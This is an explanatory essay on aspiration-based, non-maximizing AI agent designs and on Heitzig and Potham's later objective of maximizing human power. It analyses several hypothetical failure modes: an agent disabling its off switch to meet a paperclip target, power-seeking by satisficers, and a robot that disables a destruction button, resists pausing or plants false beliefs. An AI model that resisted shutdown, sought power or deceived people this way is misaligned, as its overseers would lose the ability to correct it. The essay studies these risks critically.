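For tasks with a known safe way of acting, Dima and colleagues suggest a different criterion, the agent's expected divergence from a default policy. The agent might have learned this policy by observing people. Like a quantilizer's base distribution, the policy is only as safe as the behaviour it copies.

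### Targets for several quantities

Most real tasks involve more than one quantity. SatisfIA's climate manager, for example, has to watch both temperature and GDP. *[Aspiration-based designs] Outlook* sketches how to extend Algorithm 2 to such goals, using the example of a goal that specifies how many apples to buy and the most money to spend. Dima and colleagues turned the sketch into a full algorithm in the paper they published in August 2024 and corrected in February 2025.

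With d metrics, the expected Total is a point in d-dimensional space, and the aspiration is a convex set, meaning one without dents or holes. But the set of achievable points can have a complicated shape. If a pack of apples costs two euros and the ride costs one, the butler's achievable averages, in apples and euros, fill a quadrilateral with corners at (0, 0), (2, 2.33), (4, 3.67) and (6, 4). In longer tasks, the shape can have an enormous number of corners.

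The team therefore replaces the feasibility intervals with simplices, the simplest solid shapes in each dimension. A simplex is an interval for one metric, a triangle for two and a tetrahedron for three, so d metrics need only d + 1 corners. Each corner is the expected Total of one reference policy, and the agent computes the corners for every state and every action. The simplex may leave out part of what is achievable. For example, the triangle through (0, 0), (4, 3.67) and (6, 4) does not contain the point (3, 2.9), although the butler could average three apples for 2.90 euros.

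In each state, the agent of Dima and colleagues proceeds as follows:

1. It finds the centre of its aspiration set and draws a line from there to each corner of the state's simplex. For each line, it lists the actions whose own simplices touch it.
2. It picks one action from each list and one more from all available actions without restriction. Safety criteria can guide every one of these choices.
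3. It gives each candidate an action-aspiration by shifting a copy of the aspiration set toward the candidate's simplex and shrinking the copy until it fits inside.
4. It computes probabilities for the candidates such that the mixture of their action-aspirations lies inside the original set. Among the possible solutions, it takes the one that makes the unrestricted choice most likely.

Suitable probabilities always exist because the corners of the simplex surround the centre of the aspiration set, so the shifts toward them can cancel out when the agent weights them correctly. Shrinking does no harm because each smaller copy stays inside the shifted original. The algorithm then carries the chosen action-aspiration over to the next state, again shifting and shrinking it to keep it feasible. If the world model is correct and the initial aspiration is feasible for the reference policies, the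 vector of expected Totals lies in the aspiration set.

Unlike Algorithm 2, this method uses the leeway within the target, because the mixture can lie anywhere inside the set and need not be centred. For the earlier single-metric target [2, 3], with walking as the unrestricted choice and staying home as the counterweight, the butler can walk with probability 3/4, compared with 5/7 under Algorithm 2. If the designers let the agent shrink the action-aspiration for walking to the single value 3, it can always walk and buy one pack. Shrinking faster allows more freedom now and less later, so the paper suggests a schedule that spreads the freedom evenly over the task.

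*Outlook* had proposed cutting off whatever part of a shifted set sticks out, instead of shrinking the set. Cutting leaves larger sets, but each cut can add up to d + 1 new faces. The number of corners may therefore grow very quickly, whereas shrinking preserves the set's shape.

### How long the computation takes

Dima and colleagues' proof of linear running time assumes that the agent already has its reference policies. If the aspiration set is itself a simplex, choosing an action takes time proportional to the number of actions and to d⁴, with a further factor for numerical precision. For other shapes, the bound grows with the number of corners. The kind of goal SatisfIA is meant to handle sets a separate range for each metric, which makes the aspiration set a box with 1,024 corners when there are ten metrics.

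The team has no such bound for finding suitable reference policies. Its method starts from an achievable point x inside the aspiration set and a random direction. It works backwards from the end of the task to form a policy, choosing in each state the action whose expected result, seen from x, lies closest to that direction. It then adjusts the direction and repeats until the results of d + 1 of these policies surround x. Dima and colleagues conjecture that the number of attempts grows only in proportion to d.

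The evidence comes from simulations in randomly generated decision trees with ten steps, two actions per state and two possible outcomes per action. The team ran 1,000 simulations for each number of metrics d from one to eight. The average number of attempts was always below 2d + 1, the number expected if each policy's result lay in a completely random direction from x. But each step changed every metric by a random amount between 0 and 1, and the target was 5 for each metric. An agent acting at random would average about 5 over ten steps, so the target was probably near the middle of the achievable set. The simulations therefore provide little evidence about targets near the edge of that set, where fewer policies have results on the far side of x.

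Long tasks pose a separate problem. *Outlook* proposes planning on two or more levels, with the agent dividing a task into subtasks. *[Aspiration-based designs] 2. Formal framework, basic algorithm* suggests that an action in the framework could be to give a subtask to another agent. The world model would treat that agent as part of the environment, and the next observation would be its report.

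## What commenters objected and what Heitzig did next

The sequence drew little public discussion. In May 2025, a year after publication, Heitzig's profile page listed the five posts with 44, 18, 10, 13 and 6 points. Together they had nine comments, including Heitzig's replies: four under the first post, two under the second and three under *Outlook*. The third post, on safety criteria, had none, although Heitzig's answers to his critics depend heavily on it.

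### A few trillion paperclips

A commenter on the first post applauded the attempt to design a safe AGI but thought the real danger was conflicting goals, not maximization. An agent that wants to make a few trillion paperclips and no more may still end up in deadly conflict with humanity. People who learn of its goal will want to shut it down, and its surest way to make the paperclips may be to take away their ability to interfere.

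An aspiring agent doesn't need the surest way to meet its target, because it only has to meet it on average. Suppose the target is two trillion paperclips, and people will switch the agent off at the start with probability one half. If the agent can make four trillion whenever it keeps running, it can leave the switch alone and still average two trillion. But its output would then be either zero or four trillion, whereas if it disabled the switch, it could make exactly two trillion every time. The team's preference for low variance is therefore a reason for the agent to disable the switch.

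The problem is worse if the agent can make at most three trillion. With the switch working, it averages 1.5 trillion at best, so every policy that meets the target involves tampering with the switch. The agent would still accept the task, because its feasibility interval includes what it could achieve by tampering. Designers could prevent this by computing the interval from reference policies that leave the switch alone, but they would have to foresee the problem.

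Heitzig agreed that conflicting goals are a severe problem. He said aspirations may be necessary for safety but are not a complete plan for it. In his view, an AI system's goals come from tasks that authorized people give it, so a conflict between the system and humanity is ultimately a conflict among humans. He thought the system should refuse to make a trillion paperclips because doing so would probably interfere with other people's foreseeable goals. For the most powerful systems, he suggested something like the Open Agency Architecture, a proposal by the researcher davidad in which a human jury has to approve the AI's plans.

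This answer relies on a component that the sequence does not contain for much of the agent's safety. A system needs to know a good deal about other people's goals to recognize that a task interferes with them, but the team had hoped to make agents safer without settling what people value. A jury could also reject a maximizer's dangerous plans. Heitzig expects it to reject almost every maximizing goal and approve almost only aspirations, so he wants to know how an agent can fulfil aspirations safely.

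The same commenter called quantilization a dead end, arguing that an agent can take a goal much too far without taking it to the extreme. Heitzig did not defend it and raised two more problems. Choosing at random among complete policies may be computationally intractable in long tasks unless the agent can do it step by step, and unsafe policies may not be rare enough for a random choice to avoid them.

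The second problem also affects his own designs whenever they rely on randomness. If one eligible action in a thousand is harmful and the agent chooses uniformly at random at each of a thousand steps, it has about a 63% chance of taking at least one harmful action. Heitzig concluded that explicit safety criteria, not plain randomization, should guide the choice.

### Turner's argument about satisficers

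Another comment under the first post linked to two posts by the AI safety researcher Alex Turner, who argues that satisficers tend to seek power too. In Turner's example, one action gives a robot a cherry, while another lets it choose between an apple and a banana. For any utility function that ranks the cherry first, swapping the cherry's value with the apple's or the banana's gives a function that ranks the apple or the banana first. The second action is therefore better under at least two thirds of the rearranged functions. Gaining power similarly keeps more outcomes within reach, while an agent that lets people shut it down loses most of them.

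The argument still works if the robot doesn't always choose the best fruit. Suppose the fruits are worth 10, 6 and 0 in some order, and the robot is a satisficer that picks at random among those worth at least 5. In two of the six possible orders, the cherry is worth 0 and the robot always takes one of the other fruits. In the other four, it takes the cherry half the time. So it is never more likely to take the cherry than to take one of the others.

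Turner's proof requires two properties. If two outcomes swap their values, the agent's probabilities of choosing them must swap too, and adding outcomes to a set must never make the agent less likely to choose from it. Turner says every rule that depends only on the expected utility of plans qualifies. His follow-up, *Parametrically retargetable decision-makers tend to seek power*, lists as examples expected utility maximizers and minimizers, satisficers, and quantilizers that start from a uniform distribution over plans. Turner also includes agents that accept a plan only if its expected utility equals 1, which is very close to an exact aspiration.

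Heitzig accepted that the argument applied to maximizers, satisficers and quantilizers. He said he had not found a formal proof of the broader claim, and that the reasoning seemed to assume an agent that chooses uniformly at random from some set of policies. His agents would choose by safety criteria, so he did not see how the argument applied to them.

Turner's theorems don't depend on random choice, since they also cover maximizers, which need no randomness. The theorems require that changing the utility function can switch the agent's choice from one outcome to another, which is possible under any rule that depends only on expected utility. Heitzig's conclusion can still hold, because a safety criterion can use other information, such as what kind of state an action leads to. Turner mentions a built-in bias toward less powerful options as one way to avoid the theorems' conclusion. The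 theorems also give equal weight to every rearrangement of a utility function, although designers don't choose objectives that way, so they show a tendency across possible goals and don't predict what an agent with a particular goal will do.

Still, the reply relies on the safety criteria for nearly everything, and at least one of the proposed scores can make matters worse. Suppose the butler needs eight apples. It could go to a merchant who has ten or take control of the whole market, which has 16. Either way it can then keep any number of the apples, so the target is feasible and the deviation score is zero for both actions. The extremity of aspiration is 0.36 for going to the merchant, because eight is near the upper end of the interval [0, 10], and zero for taking over the market, because eight is exactly in the middle of [0, 16]. An agent that minimized this score would therefore take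 over the market, even though the merchant had enough apples.

Disordering potential gives the right result in this case. It is log 11 (about 2.40) for the merchant and log 17 (about 2.83) for the market, because controlling the market gives the butler more options. In his reply to the comment, Heitzig said the team was looking for criteria that measure the agent's power, resources or control at each step. Candidates included the number of states the agent can reach and Turner's measure of how much an action changes the agent's ability to pursue other goals. Counting reachable states might be intractable, but he thought a recursive approximation could be good enough.

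Even a perfect measure of power would only help the agent choose among ways of meeting its target. If they all require a lot of power, as in the second paperclip case, the agent must either seek power or miss the target.

### A summary and a correction

The discussion under *[Aspiration-based designs] 2. Formal framework, basic algorithm* was friendlier. Heitzig replied "Exactly!" to a commenter's summary of the idea. In that summary, the agent randomly combines policies with expected values above and below the target. The policies should come from some "mostly safe" distribution, because the ones closest to the target might involve optimizing for exactly that number. Updating the aspiration would keep track of which policy the agent is aiming for, and the commenter hoped this would also work when the agent's ability to plan is limited.

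This describes the team's hopes better than it describes Algorithm 1. The algorithm accepts any pair of candidates on either side of the target and doesn't provide a mostly safe distribution to draw them from. It also computes the feasibility intervals for the whole task before the agent's first action, so it doesn't show how the method would work with limited planning.

A reader commenting on *Outlook* caught a mathematical mistake. For d metrics, the agent needs d + 1 reference policies, each of which maximizes a different weighted sum of the metrics. *Outlook* originally required these d + 1 sums to be linearly independent, which is impossible because a d-dimensional space has at most d linearly independent directions. Heitzig changed the condition to require that the directions surround the origin. If the metrics are apples and euros spent, for example, one policy could maximize apples,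 another could maximize spending, and a third could minimize the sum of the two.

The corrected condition can be met, but it does not guarantee a usable triangle. In the shopping trip with two-euro packs and a one-euro ride, walking to the market and buying two packs maximizes both apples and spending. Two of the three corners are therefore the same point, which reduces the triangle to a line from (0, 0) to (6, 4). The search procedure that Dima and colleagues later developed avoids this problem.

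### From aspirations to human power

In January 2026, the page for *Aspiration-based, non-maximizing AI agent designs* still listed the sequence as "ongoing", with the same five posts. The promised posts on test environments and farsighted safety criteria had not appeared. The multi-metric paper had worked out part of *Outlook*, but Heitzig had turned to a different kind of objective.

Heitzig and the independent researcher Ram Potham proposed that an AI agent should increase the power of the people around it. *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power* (2025) defines power as the ability to attain a wide range of possible goals. The agent, which they call a robot, estimates the probability that a person would reach each goal they might have, without trying to find out what anyone actually wants. The estimates allow for human mistakes and for how other people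 and the robot itself will behave. The robot squares these probabilities, adds them up and takes the base-2 logarithm.

A person who can choose between two certain outcomes has log₂(1 + 1) = 1 bit of power. Someone who can choose between two coin tosses, with four possible outcomes in all, can reach each outcome with probability at most 1/2, and so has log₂(4 × (1/2)²) = 0 bits. Squaring the probabilities rewards the robot for making people's options reliable. Because the measure allows for mistakes, it also discourages the robot from offering too many options.

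The robot then combines everyone's power, now and in the future, giving extra weight to people who have little. Heitzig and Potham set this weighting so that no gain by a second person can make up for the loss of someone's last binary choice, but gains by several people together can. If three people have one bit each, the robot's score improves when one of them drops to zero and the other two rise above two bits. In *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI*, Heitzig and Potham (2026) show that, in general, if everyone starts with one bit, protecting one person's last choice against gains by k others requires an inequality parameter ξ of at least log₂(k + 1). The earlier paper used ξ = 1, which protects against gains by only one other person. Protecting against gains by eight billion would require a ξ of about 33.

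In a small experiment in the 2025 paper, a robot and a human move around a grid where a locked door separates the human from their goal, a green square. The robot does not know the goal and treats every open cell as a possible one. It learned by trial and error in five independent training runs, and in all five it fetched the key, unlocked the door and moved out of the way. This shows that the objective can produce useful help without any information about the person's goal. But in a grid with one human and one locked door, opening the door is the obvious way to increase human power, so the experiment provides little evidence about situations where empowering people conflicts with respecting their wishes.

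Heitzig and Potham describe several such situations. The robot might give people false beliefs about how others will behave if accurate beliefs would make them worse at reaching their goals. It might gain more power than the people it helps, for instance by doing research that only it can understand. It might interfere with its off switch. In a simple model in the 2026 paper, the robot usually disables a button that would destroy it, because people would permanently lose its help. It usually leaves a pause button working, unless people are too likely to press it or its help is worth too much to them.

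The last condition is troubling, because a more capable robot would have more reason to refuse a pause. Heitzig and Potham say it isn't clear that such effects are undesirable, since they occur only when they increase total human power. That defence holds only if the measure is right, and people may most want to pause the robot when they suspect the measure is wrong. Heitzig and Potham call for independent attempts to find flaws in the whole approach, and they warn that a robot could learn an inaccurate but convenient world model and engage in wishful thinking about how much power people have.

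### Soft maximization and the ban on maximizing

The sequence had ruled out letting an AGI maximize any function of the state of the world. Human power, as Heitzig and Potham define it, is such a function. Their robot has no target for human power and always prefers more of it to less, unlike a butler who has a reason to stop buying apples when he reaches his target of 21.

Their robot maximizes only softly, however. It chooses actions at random, with higher probabilities for those it expects to lead to more power. It also predicts the future assuming it will keep choosing this way, so unlike Algorithm 1, it never has to work out the maximizing policy. The robot is arguably not a maximizer by the team's definition, which counts only algorithms that search for a function's maximum.

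In practice the difference can disappear. In the 2026 paper, each extra bit of long-term human power multiplies an action's probability by 2^β, where β sets how strongly the robot maximizes. The grid experiment used β = 5, so one extra bit makes an action 32 times as likely, and ten extra bits make it about 10¹⁵ times as likely. When actions differ that much on the measure, the robot will almost always take the one with the highest score, even if the score is wrong. Heitzig and Potham give this risk as their reason for keeping β finite, since the measure will almost certainly miss some aspects of power. The same worry about misspecified objectives motivated the sequence.

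The new approach technically obeys the ban, at least on a generous reading, but gives up much of its intent. It keeps another of the sequence's premises, that designers can make an agent safer without settling what people value. The measure also develops an idea from the comment threads, where Heitzig wanted to use the agent's own power, which it should keep low, as a criterion for choosing among plans. The papers instead make human power the goal itself.

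Neither paper mentions aspirations in its main text. The closest link is a remark in the 2026 paper that a robot could pursue some other quantity under the constraint that long-term human power does not fall, or does not drop below its initial level. Heitzig and Potham note that such a constraint might be impossible to satisfy, and they do not explore the option further.

It would fit the earlier work quite well. For one setting of the parameters, a simple transformation turns long-term human power into an expected sum of contributions from each step, much like a Total. A minimum level of human power could then be one side of an aspiration set in the multi-metric algorithm, next to a target for apples or temperature. But people's power at each step depends on what the robot will do later, and the aspiration algorithms require the Deltas before the agent has settled on a policy.
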